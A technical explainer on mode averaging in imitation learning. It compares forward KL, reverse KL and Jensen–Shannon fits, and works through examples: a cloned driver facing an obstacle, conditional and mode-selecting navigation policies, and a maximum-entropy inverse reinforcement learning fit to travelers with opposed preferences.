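# Mode averaging when one reward or policy is fit to demonstrations of several strategies

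## What it means to average strategies, and how a fit is scored

Mode averaging is a failure in imitation learning. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from examples of someone doing it, and mode averaging can happen when the examples show more than one way of doing the task. Suppose half the people who walk past a tree go left of it and half go right. A program that averages their paths walks into the tree, even though everyone it learned from avoided it.

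### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A demonstration is one recorded example of the task. It lists the states the demonstrator was in, such as positions or camera images, and the action taken in each, such as a steering angle. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Researchers call the demonstrator "the expert", regardless of skill.

The learner uses the demonstrations to build a policy, a rule that gives either one action or a probability distribution over actions for each state. A policy that gives one action per state can always go left at the tree or always go right, but only a policy that gives a distribution can go each way half the time.

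Behavior cloning, the most direct way to get a policy, uses supervised learning on recorded state-action pairs to train a model to predict the action from the state. Liu's lecture notes, *Imitation Learning*, list among its strengths that it is simple and doesn't require anyone to design a reward. A reward is a function that scores states and actions by how desirable they are. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that the expert might have been pursuing, then finds a policy that does well on it. The reason for inferring a reward first, according to Arenz and Neumann (2020) in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, is that a reward may carry over better than a policy to a changed environment. The best-known version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), assumes that trajectories become exponentially more likely as their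 reward rises.

Arenz and Neumann point out that researchers often give policy cloning and reward fitting the same formal goal, which is for the learner's distribution over states and actions to be nearly the same as the expert's. Much of the argument about averaging is over how to measure the difference between the two distributions.

### Where several strategies come from

The simplest source of multiple strategies is a single expert with no preference between them. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the tree, where the expert turns left or right with equal probability because both work. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes tasks that leave the order of their goals open from tasks with one goal that people reach by different paths.

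Data from several experts also varies with their skill, habits and preferences. Even if each expert is consistent, with one always passing on the left and another always on the right, the pooled data will contain both strategies.

The remaining source is a factor that the expert can observe and the learner can't. For example, a driver might go left because of a cyclist outside the camera's view. The situations with and without the cyclist then look to the learner like one state with two actions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) considers a related case, in which the learner has a shorter memory than the expert.

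This last source is harder to deal with than the others. A policy that goes left and right in the demonstrated proportions is good if the expert was indifferent, but if the expert was reacting to a cyclist, the same policy sometimes turns toward the cyclist even though it reproduces the data faithfully.

### What counts as a mode

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give a definition precise enough to count with. Fix a state $s$. The actions the expert may take there all fall inside a finite number of sets,

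$$C_1(s),\; C_2(s),\;\dots,\; C_{K(s)}(s),$$

and the smallest distance between any two of these sets is greater than zero. Each set is a mode, that is, one valid strategy for that state. Passing the tree with one metre to spare or with two belongs to the same mode if the expert also uses everything in between. Left and right are separate modes because the expert never does what lies between them.

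Under this definition, the number of modes can differ from state to state, so a task as a whole has no single number. Just before the tree there are two modes, but far down the path, or once the walker has begun to pass on one side, there may be only one. A dataset can therefore contain many left and right trajectories but have more than one mode in only a few of its states. The definition also works when an "action" is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once.

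Datres and colleagues say that a learner represents a mode if it gives that set more than some threshold probability $\tau$. Counting the represented modes, and measuring how much probability falls outside all of them, is enough to tell three outcomes apart:

- In mode averaging, the learner's behavior falls between the demonstrated modes, where no demonstrator acts.
- In mode covering, the learner gives probability to every demonstrated mode. It may or may not also fill the gap between them.
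- In mode collapse, the learner keeps some of the demonstrated modes and loses the others.

Covering and averaging can occur together. A single broad bell curve centred on the tree covers both left and right, because it gives each some probability, but its most likely action is straight ahead. Ke and colleagues use "mode covering" in this sense, to mean taking in both modes and the region between them. Other writers use the phrase as praise for a policy that goes cleanly left or cleanly right. These conflicting uses cause much of the confusion in the literature.

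How much harm averaging does depends on what lies between the strategies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a cup that can be grasped by the handle or by the rim, where an average of the two grasps may fail to hold it. Datres and colleagues mention that a robot arm can often put its hand in the same place with quite different joint angles. Averaging two such sets of angles generally puts the hand somewhere else. But they also acknowledge that the midpoint is sometimes a good action. In an open field, for example, averaging a path that veers left with one that veers right gives a shorter path.

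Researchers disagree about whether collapsing to one strategy is a problem. Ke and colleagues argue that one working strategy is enough for many tasks, and that trying to recover every mode is slow. Datres and colleagues reply, in effect, that a robot may need the discarded strategy when an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the other. One strategy is enough for a robot that only has to get past the tree, but not for predicting which way other people will walk.

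### Three ways to score a fit

Write $p(a)$ for the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in some state, and $q(a)$ for the learner's probability. A divergence is a number that measures how far apart the two distributions are. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions because it isn't symmetric:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},\qquad
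\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Amos (2026) explains in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that the names "forward" and "reverse" refer only to the order of the arguments when $p$ is fixed and $q$ is optimized. Older texts call the forward fit the moment projection (M-projection) and the reverse fit the information projection (I-projection).

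Forward KL averages over the expert's actions. If the expert sometimes goes right and the learner's probability of going right shrinks toward zero, the ratio inside the logarithm and the score both grow without limit. Forward KL therefore penalizes leaving out anything the expert does. It penalizes actions the expert never takes only mildly and indirectly. Suppose the learner has left and right in the correct proportions but puts a share $g$ of its probability on the gap between them. Every demonstrated action then has $1-g$ times the probability it should have, and the forward KL is $-\log(1-g)$. This is small when $g$ is small, even if going through the gap means hitting a tree.

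Reverse KL averages over what the learner does. It is infinite if the learner puts any probability on an action the expert never takes, but the penalty for missing a mode is finite. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that if the target is a mixture of components that don't overlap, and the learner copies one component of weight $w$ exactly, the reverse KL is $-\log w$. For a walker who always goes left where the experts split evenly, this is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A learner that can represent only one component therefore does best by copying the one with the largest weight.

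The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their equal mixture $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and bounded. Neither $p$ nor $q$ is ever more than twice $m$, so no logarithm in the sum exceeds $\log 2$, and neither does the total. The divergence penalizes both missing modes and invented behavior, but each penalty is finite, so it's unclear in advance which fault a learner will show when it can't avoid both. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single round Gaussian to data with several clusters, and the Jensen–Shannon fit settled on one cluster and ignored other parts of the data. Ke and colleagues hold that either fault can occur, depending on the task, the demonstrations and where the optimization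 starts.

### Maximum likelihood is forward KL

Behavior cloning with a probabilistic policy usually maximizes likelihood: it looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. That sounds like a neutral choice, but it amounts to picking a divergence. Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL gives

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)\;=\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;+\;H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

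Maximum likelihood minimizes the left side, given enough data for the sample average to match the true one. The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the expert, so any policy that minimizes the left side also minimizes the forward KL, averaged over the states the expert visited.

Ke and colleagues show that the result extends from single actions to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The starting-state and environment probabilities are the same for expert and learner, so they cancel in the ratio $p/q$ and leave only the action probabilities. Cloning one step at a time is therefore the same as minimizing forward KL between complete trajectories.

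Minimizing squared error is also equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, as Liu notes. The number with the smallest average squared distance to a set of actions is their mean, and the mean of left and right is straight ahead. MaxEnt IRL also fits its reward by maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations, so Arenz and Neumann class it as a forward-KL method.

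Forward KL is the default largely because it is convenient, since it needs only recordings of the expert. Computing the reverse KL also requires the probability that the expert would take each of the learner's actions, which recordings don't contain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the information projection (reverse KL) as often difficult to carry out and the moment projection (forward KL) as relatively easy. Adversarial imitation avoids this difficulty by training a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's, then using its output in place of the unknown ratio of their probabilities. The best-known adversarial method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Ke and colleagues identify its objective, apart from an entropy term, as an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

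### When the choice of divergence matters

All three divergences are zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. If a learner's policy class, the set of policies it can represent, contains the expert's distribution, then forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon are all minimized by the same policy, which goes left and right in the expert's proportions and never straight on. Arenz and Neumann make this point for imitation learning, and Theis and colleagues make it for generative models in general, with the added condition of unlimited data. The divergences favor different policies only when the learner cannot match the expert's distribution exactly. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) also found that the choice of divergence then strongly influences which model is learned.

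Forward KL averages modes and reverse KL picks one only when the model cannot represent them all. The usual shorthand omits this condition, as does the 2018 survey. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) includes it, saying that the forward fit makes a model "average over modes that it cannot represent", while the reverse fit makes it ignore them.

The effect of reverse KL also depends on what the learner can represent. A learner able to hold both sides of the tree lowers its reverse KL from $\log 2$ to zero by doing so. *CoDMD*'s claim that reverse KL never penalizes the absence of uncovered modes is therefore true only of a learner confined to a single component. Pinsker's inequality shows that if the KL in either direction is below $\delta$, no outcome's probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, applies this to forward KL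 and presents it as a guarantee of diversity that training based on reverse KL can't offer, but a small reverse KL gives the same guarantee. A restricted learner may be unable to make either KL small.

Under a real restriction, forward and reverse KL fail differently, which can matter for safety. *Expected Information Maximization* (2020) illustrates this with an obstacle between the start and the target. The forward fit hits the obstacle, while the reverse fit drops one of the two routes and reaches the target. Arenz and Neumann, like Ke and colleagues, prefer reverse KL because a policy that has lost some variety at least does things an expert has done.

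Liu distinguishes how complicated a function of the state a network can compute from how expressive its output distribution is. A huge network that outputs a single Gaussian still has one peak per state, and adding layers only makes the mean a more complicated function of the state. A mixture of Gaussians is an improvement, but *Expected Information Maximization* notes that averaging can persist because the right number of components is usually unknown. With fewer components than modes, at least one component may have to cover the gap between two modes.

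Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step, can in principle represent many modes. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) assumes a policy class expressive enough for the task. If such a policy still averages strategies or loses one, the divergence alone can't explain it. There may be too little data, training may stop short of the minimum, or the procedure for sampling actions from the trained model may favor one strategy.

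## A cloned driver facing one obstacle

Ke and colleagues open their paper with a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right. A fixed-variance Gaussian policy cloned from this driver goes straight into the obstacle. The example is simple enough to work out exactly, so we can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the policy's shape.

Let a single number $a$ stand for the position at which the car passes, and let the obstacle fill everything from −0.5 to 0.5. Half the experts aim for −1 and half for +1. Each group scatters around its target with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the experts' distribution is

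$$p(a)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(a;-1,\,0.2^2)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(a;1,\,0.2^2).$$

An expert hits the obstacle only by straying 2.5 standard deviations toward it, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

### Why squared error points at the obstacle

A regression policy outputs one number $f$ for this state, and training adjusts $f$ to make the average squared error small. Write $\bar a$ for the experts' mean. Adding and subtracting it inside the square gives

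$$\mathbb E[(f-a)^2]=(f-\bar a)^2+\mathbb E[(a-\bar a)^2],$$

because the cross term averages to zero. Only the first part depends on $f$, so the best output is $\bar a=\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(1)=0$, the dead centre of the obstacle.

In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) proves more generally that a flexible enough network trained with squared error on unlimited data outputs the average of the targets at each input. Bishop warns that the "average of several correct target values is not necessarily itself a correct value".

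The second part of the sum is the variance, $0.2^2+1^2=1.04$, which training can't reduce. A policy that always steers to +1 would be far safer, but its squared error is 2.04, almost twice the clone's. As Bishop also notes, squared error can't distinguish the true distribution from any other with the same mean and variance. Experts who all aimed at the centre of the obstacle with a scatter of 1.02 would produce the same clone.

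Trained networks don't always reach this exact minimum. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on cloned driving, says that when modes are separated, a network may output the undesirable mean or collapse to the dominant mode.

### Four clones compared

A Gaussian policy outputs a bell curve instead of one number. If its designer fixes the standard deviation at 0.2, maximum likelihood again puts the mean at 0, and a car that samples from this clone hits the obstacle 98.8% of the time. If training also fits the standard deviation, the maximum-likelihood variance equals the mean squared error, 1.04. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.02, and the car hits the obstacle 37.6% of the time.

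The wider clone is safer only because it is erratic. It swings out beyond ±1.5 about 14% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the experts. Both clones hit the obstacle every time if they execute the mean of the bell curve instead of a sample.

The table also includes a clone that copies one group of experts and a clone with two Gaussian components. The divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

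| Clone | Mean | Standard deviation | Hits obstacle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, centred | 0 | 0.2 | 98.8% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Broad, centred | 0 | 1.02 | 37.6% | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| One side only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 24.3 | 0.69 |
| Two components | −1 and 1 | 0.2 each | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |

The forward figures are easy to derive because the two groups of experts hardly overlap. For the broad clone,

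$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\log\frac{1.04}{0.04}-\log 2\approx 0.94.$$

The $\log 2$ appears because each group holds half of the experts' probability. For the clone that copies the right-hand group, the experts on the right add no penalty. Those on the left lie ten standard deviations from the clone's mean and add $10^2/2=50$ nats. Averaging over both groups gives 25, and subtracting $\log 2$ leaves 24.3.

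In the reverse direction, the one-sided clone scores $\log 2$, the same as the walker who always goes left of the tree. The broad clone scores 3.7 because it spends more than a third of its time in the gap, where its density at the centre is about 53,000 times the experts'.

The one-sided clone has the highest forward KL, higher even than the narrow clone that nearly always crashes. It also has the lowest reverse KL of the single Gaussians, by a wide margin. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) shows that both results are general. The Gaussian with the lowest forward KL always matches the mean and variance of its target, while the Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL fits one of two equal humps once they are far enough apart.

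Minka adds that the best such approximation depends on which properties of the target matter. The one-sided clone, for example, steers safely but is not useful for predicting where other cars will pass.

The two-component clone avoids the choice. Bishop's remedy, the mixture density network, outputs the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians for each input, and with two Gaussians it can reproduce these experts exactly.

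An even split is the worst case for regression. If a share $w$ of the experts goes right, the mean is $2w-1$, which lies inside the obstacle only when $w$ is between 25% and 75%. With 90% going right, the mean is 0.8 and a regression policy passes safely, while a Gaussian clone with its standard deviation fixed at 0.2 hits the obstacle 6.7% of the time. Learning the standard deviation in training now does harm, because it grows to 0.63 to cover the few drivers who go left, and the car then hits the obstacle about 30% of the time.

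### From one decision to a whole drive

A drive consists of many steering decisions, and the shares of the two strategies differ from one state to the next. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, give the formula for this case while studying how to make policies hard to copy. A random draw decides which expert produces each whole trajectory, and the recordings omit who it was. With unlimited data, a clone that sees only the current state $s$ learns the mixture

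$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_i p(i\mid s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $p(i\mid s)$ is the probability that expert $i$ was in control, given that the car is in state $s$. A regression clone outputs the mean of this mixture, $\sum_i p(i\mid s)\,\mu_i(s)$, where $\mu_i(s)$ is expert $i$'s average action there. The weights are therefore the shares of each strategy among the experts who reach that state, which can be very different from the shares in the dataset as a whole.

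Suppose all the drivers start in the middle of the road and drift apart gradually. At some distance before the obstacle, the left-going cars have an average lateral position of −0.3 and the right-going cars +0.3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.2. The left-going cars are still steering for −1 and the right-going cars for +1. By Bayes' rule, a car at position $y$ belongs to the right-going group with probability $1/(1+e^{-15y})$, and the cloned steering target is $\tanh(7.5y)$.

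| Car's position $y$ | Right-going share | Cloned steering target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 0.98 |

A car 0.1 to the right of the middle already has a target clear of the obstacle, and at 0.3 the clone behaves almost exactly like a right-going expert. Averaging causes harm early, while left-going and right-going cars still occupy the same positions.

A little drift can help the clone avoid the obstacle, because any displacement moves its target further toward the same side. Whether it moves over in time depends on the distance left to the obstacle. A car that stays near the middle for too long enters positions between the two groups, where few experts drove and the data provide little guidance. Liu describes how such errors compound. If the clone errs by $\epsilon$ per step on the experts' own states, its total cost over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$,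 because early mistakes lead to unfamiliar states and further mistakes.

Each behavior's overall share of the dataset can still matter. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, assume that each behavior occupies its own states, such as opening a drawer in one place and moving a slider in another. The cloning loss is then a sum over behaviors, each weighted by its share of the data, so common behaviors dominate training. A flexible enough policy could fit every behavior perfectly, since no state requires two different actions. The imbalance hurts because all the behaviors share one set of network parameters. This is a different problem from having two strategies that require different actions in the same state.

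Blending strategies can also fail without averaging actions. Zhan and colleagues tested clones on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent loses a point per step until it reaches a corner. The actions are discrete and the clone stores a separate distribution for every square, so it can represent the experts' mixture exactly. Blending two ordinary, nearly optimal experts did no harm. The pair averaged −16.74 and their clone −16.67. Zhan and colleagues then deliberately trained two experts so that any clone of them would perform badly. That pair did about as well as the first, averaging −16.24, but their clone averaged −44.27, no better than a nearly random policy.

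Each expert follows one plan for a whole trajectory, but the clone in effect picks an expert at random again at every square. This switching is harmless if either expert's next move brings the agent closer to the goal, but ruinous if each expert's detours and pauses make sense only as part of that expert's own plan. A clone with memory can avoid the problem by using the trajectory so far to work out whose plan it is following. In preliminary tests that assumed an observer with such memory, Zhan and colleagues could no longer find experts that performed well while their clone did badly.

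Early cloned vehicles also failed to settle on one direction. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) quotes Pomerleau's report that at a fork "the network may output two widely discrepant travel directions", and that the steering then often oscillated. *Diffusion-2BC* reports a related problem with a basic diffusion policy, which could express conflicting left and right decisions but drove inconsistently through complex city streets when it had no route to follow.

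### Measured failures, and cases where the mean is good enough

Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, ran almost exactly the one-step calculation. Their demonstrations came from a symmetric pair of Gaussians with modes at −1 and 1, and the learner was rewarded for choosing an action close to either mode. Cloning predicted −0.07. The formula $2w-1$ gives this value, instead of zero, for a sample with 46.5% of its actions on the right. Under the paper's reward function, an action at either mode earns about 0.98, and an action of −0.07 earns less than a ten-millionth.

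Their alternative, Adversarial Behavioral Cloning (ABC), replaces squared error with a learned loss. At the recorded states, a classifier learns to distinguish the experts' actions from other actions, which are random at first and later include the policy's own outputs. Training moves the policy's single output toward the action the classifier rates as most expert-like. The classifier rates zero poorly because no expert chooses it, so the output moves toward one of the modes. Unlike most adversarial imitation methods, ABC never has to run the policy in the environment.

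Hudson and colleagues also built a two-dimensional navigation task in which an agent starts at the bottom left and can head for a target at the top left or one at the bottom right. Touching a square in the middle ends the episode. They recorded 1,000 trajectories to each target. When trained on trajectories to only one target, cloning and ABC performed similarly. Cloning scored 758 and ABC 778 for the top left, and cloning scored 779 and ABC 751 for the bottom right. When trained on both sets together, cloning scored 0.22 and ABC scored 758.

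Pooling made the clone fail, even though it added only correct demonstrations and removed none. The agent must choose at the start, where the weights are equal, so it has no time to drift clear. ABC succeeds by giving up one of the targets, and the paper leaves open which divergence the learned loss minimizes. Hudson and colleagues say they designed the tests to show the method's strengths.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports the same failure in a robot that had to push a block past an obstacle to a target. Of the 100 demonstrations, half went left around the obstacle and half went right. The cloned policy pushed the block straight ahead into the obstacle. A controller that instead learned to estimate the distance to the goal pushed the block around the obstacle.

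The mean can mislead even without a second strategy. Hudson and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper on 200 good trajectories, then added 100 from a random policy. The random actions shift the average action but not the most common one. Cloning's score fell from 631 to 10, while ABC's fell only from 622 to 527.

Still, Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that the mean is often good enough. In the driving example, it is harmless where one strategy has nearly all the weight or the strategies are close together. Two equally weighted Gaussian groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, form a single peak when their targets are at most 0.4 apart, and the mean is then the experts' most common action.

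Averaging is also harmless when the policy chooses from a list of actions. Bishop shows that a network trained on category labels still learns an average, but the average of labels is a set of probabilities. If half the experts steer left and half steer right, the probabilities of "left", "straight" and "right" are one half, zero and one half. These match what the experts do, and choosing the most likely label never sends the car straight on.

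An early off-road robot shows how much regression can do in practice. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a network with squared error on 95,000 pairs of camera images from a half-metre truck that a person drove by remote control. They asked the driver to be consistent, going straight when nothing was near and turning at about the same distance from each obstacle.

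The network's steering category (left, straight or right) differed from the driver's in 35.8% of test frames. LeCun and colleagues attribute some of these mismatches to obstacles that the truck could pass on either side. They judge from the steering record that the truck would have hit only a few obstacles. Their paper doesn't test why averaging did so little harm. One plausible reason is that few real obstacles sit exactly in the middle of the path, so most views favor one side.

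### Telling the policy which way to pass

The weighted mean also suggests a remedy. If the policy receives the chosen passage $c$ along with the state, its best squared-error output becomes

$$\mathbb E[a\mid s,c]=\sum_i p(i\mid s,c)\,\mu_i(s).$$

When $c$ identifies the strategy, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The policy then averages only within that strategy, so even an ordinary regression network can pass the obstacle.

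Codevilla and colleagues introduced this idea to camera-based driving. During training, the network receives a command such as "turn right at the next intersection" with each image. After training, a passenger or a navigation system supplies the command. They considered treating the driver's choice as random but rejected it because a car that learned to turn without crashing would still "wander the streets", and nobody could tell it where to go.

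The command enters the network in one of two ways. In one design, it is an extra input, which the network can learn to ignore. In the other, it selects one of several output branches, each of which learns the actions for one command.

An obstacle-avoiding robot has no passenger to tell it which side of each chair or table to take, so it has to find its own commands. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute these commands from the scene in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*. Their robot sees a map of the 3-by-3-metre square around it. For each obstacle, a fixed procedure finds the point nearest the robot and draws a line through it, at right angles to the direction from that point to the robot. Points where these lines cross one another or the edge of the map are candidate passages. A crossing of two obstacles' lines usually marks the gap between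 them, and a crossing with the map's edge marks a way around one side. The procedure discards any point that is on the far side of a line from the robot, and adds the goal as a candidate when the way there is clear.

The robot then learns from demonstrations what it can't learn from geometry. A planner with the whole map produced about 10,000 trajectories but didn't record which passage it was following, so Peng and colleagues label each step with the candidate passage that best fits the next eight steps of motion, about two seconds. They look ahead because trajectories on different routes can have overlapping actions at a given moment.

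A high-level network learns to choose a passage from the map, the goal and the previous choice. A low-level network learns the action for that passage by minimizing squared error against two targets, the planner's action and a reference action that points at the passage. The reference action gets more weight near obstacles. At run time, the robot takes only the most likely passage, so it never blends actions for different passages.

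The comparison used 250 test cases with obstacle counts that occur in the training data and 30 new maps with other counts. All the methods learned from the same demonstrations, except the fixed rule in the table, which involves no learning.

| Method | Success, familiar counts | Success, new counts |
|---|---|---|
| Regression clone | 42.8% | 20.0% |
| Decision Transformer (regression given a desired return) | 29.1% | 15.3% |
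| Behavior Transformer (clusters of demonstrated actions) | 34.8% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion policy | 42.7% | 18.7% |
| One network, all passages as extra input | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Fixed rule: take the passage nearest the goal | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Learned choice, planner's actions only | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| Learned choice, reference actions only | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Full method | 96.5% | 95.2% |

The network that received every passage as extra input did no better than the plain clone. Supplying the alternatives as input doesn't prevent averaging if the policy never has to choose one. Codevilla and colleagues' command input differs because it carries only the chosen option, but the result supports their worry that a network may make poor use of extra information.

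The regression clone moved smoothly and crashed, as expected from averaging. The diffusion policy and the Behavior Transformer, which can represent several actions, changed direction abruptly far more often than the full method and crashed about as often as the clone. Peng and colleagues interpret this as switching between routes. They caution that nobody has confirmed these explanations for individual collisions, and that the generative policies might separate the routes if trained on many more demonstrations.

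Much of the improvement comes from the geometry of the computed passages, which the baselines lacked, rather than from imitation. The variant with the highest success rate ignored the planner's actions when learning to steer, and imitating those actions mainly made the paths shorter and smoother. The demonstrations did matter for choosing the passage, because the fixed rule switched passages about three times as often as the full method and often ran out of time. The full method also ran on a two-legged robot indoors without retraining, though only among stationary obstacles.

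*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) takes the split further and applies it to moving obstacles. Its expert is an optimizer that plans a separate path for every combination of sides on which to pass the obstacles, so four obstacles require 16 paths. The expert chooses the path that scores best, somewhat favoring its previous choice. The learned network predicts only a side for each obstacle. The optimizer then plans one path for that prediction and another for the previous choice, and all the steering comes from those plans. In 100 simulated runs, the system reached 93% of the expert's success rate. It needed 18.6 milliseconds per decision on one processor thread, while the expert needed 35.5 milliseconds on sixteen threads.

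With several obstacles, the best side to pass one on can depend on the others, since a neighboring obstacle may block the gap. Lee and colleagues therefore give the network the predicted gap between each pair of obstacles. Versions of the network without that information kept proposing the same side however narrow the gap became, and got stuck at blocked passages.

A network that predicts sides one obstacle at a time can still blend strategies, though more subtly. If passing left of both obstacles and passing right of both are equally good, neither side is better for either obstacle alone, so the network could propose left of one and right of the other, a combination the expert never uses. The optimizer's comparison with the previous choice offers some protection, but only if that choice was good.

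## One maximum-entropy reward for travelers who want different things

Fitting a reward can be safer than fitting a policy, because a reward can score left and right equally high and the middle low. Whether a fitted reward does this depends on its features, which are the trajectory properties it can score. MaxEnt IRL matches the averages of those features, and an average may not show that the demonstrators wanted opposite things.

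### From average features to a reward

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method to predict drivers' routes. They describe a trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $f(\xi)$, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. Its reward is a weighted sum of these features, $w\cdot f(\xi)$, and the task is to find the weights $w$.

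Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favors some trajectories over others only as far as the averages require. If $\bar f$ is the demonstrators' average, the problem is

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\xi P(\xi)=1,\quad \sum_\xi P(\xi)f(\xi)=\bar f.$$

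Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the first constraint and a vector of multipliers $w$ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\xi)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\xi)-1+\lambda+w\cdot f(\xi)=0$, and therefore

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\xi'}e^{w\cdot f(\xi')}.$$

The multipliers are the reward weights. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. Models that assign probability one action at a time can give trajectories with equal rewards different probabilities. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, such a model can give those two 25% each and the third 50%.

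Maximum likelihood determines the weights. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations and its gradient are

$$\ell(w)=w\cdot\bar f-\log Z(w),\qquad \nabla\ell(w)=\bar f-\mathbb E_w[f].$$

The gradient of $\ell$ is the average feature values in the demonstrations minus the average under the model. If the demonstrators paid less in tolls than the model predicts, training lowers the weight on tolls. Because $\ell$ is concave, training can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one.

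Computing the expected features takes the most work because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths. A backward pass from the possible end states adds up exponentiated rewards and yields a probability for each action. A forward pass from the start then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. When actions have random outcomes, the method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior.

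The demonstrations appear in $\ell$ only through $\bar f$. For trips on the same network, any two datasets with the same average features therefore produce the same reward, even if one comes from two opposed groups and the other from people who all want the same thing. The maximum-entropy fit generalizes the forward-KL fit of a Gaussian by matching the averages of the designer's features instead of the mean and variance. Some other reward-learning methods use a different objective. For example, Arenz and Neumann classify adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) as a reverse-KL method.

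### Four routes and two kinds of traveler

Suppose travelers can take four routes, each with two features, toll and travel time. Half the travelers weight a unit of toll three times as heavily as a unit of time, and the other half do the reverse. Each traveler takes the route that minimizes their own weighted sum of toll and time.

| Route | Toll | Time | Cost if toll matters more | Cost if time matters more | Travelers | Pooled fit |
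|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 50% | 27% |
| R2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 50% | 27% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 35% |
| D | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 12% |

The travelers' average toll and average time are both 1.5. Because the example is symmetric, both features get the same weight $w$, and the rewards of the four routes are $3w$, $3w$, $2w$ and $6w$. An equal split between R1 and R2 already has the right averages, so whatever probability the model gives to C and D must balance. C lies 0.5 below the average on both features and D lies 1.5 above it, so C has to be three times as likely as D. Then $e^{2w}=3e^{6w}$, and

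$$w=-\tfrac14\log 3\approx-0.27.$$

The fit gives both demonstrated routes some probability, so it covers the modes, but it also gives 47% to routes that nobody takes. Its most likely route is C, and a planner that maximizes the reward takes C every time.

More data won't help, because the averages would stay the same. A town where three quarters of the travelers take C and one quarter take D would also have the same averages, so its pooled fit is identical even though nobody there ever uses R1 or R2.

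C is a mistaken prediction of what travelers do, but a bus company that has to run one route for everybody should choose it. C has a cost of 4 for each group, while R1 or R2 would have a cost of 3 for one group and 9 for the other.

### Removing a route reverses the weights

Now close D, which nobody used. The travelers behave exactly as before, but the only way to match averages of 1.5 with the remaining routes is to give C no probability at all. Its probability under the model is

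$$P(C)=\frac{e^{2w}}{2e^{3w}+e^{2w}}=\frac{1}{2e^{w}+1},$$

which falls toward zero only as $w$ grows toward plus infinity. It is 33% at $w=0$, 16% at $w=1$ and 2.4% at $w=3$. The likelihood keeps rising, so training pushes both weights up without end. The fitted reward now treats tolls and delays as attractions.

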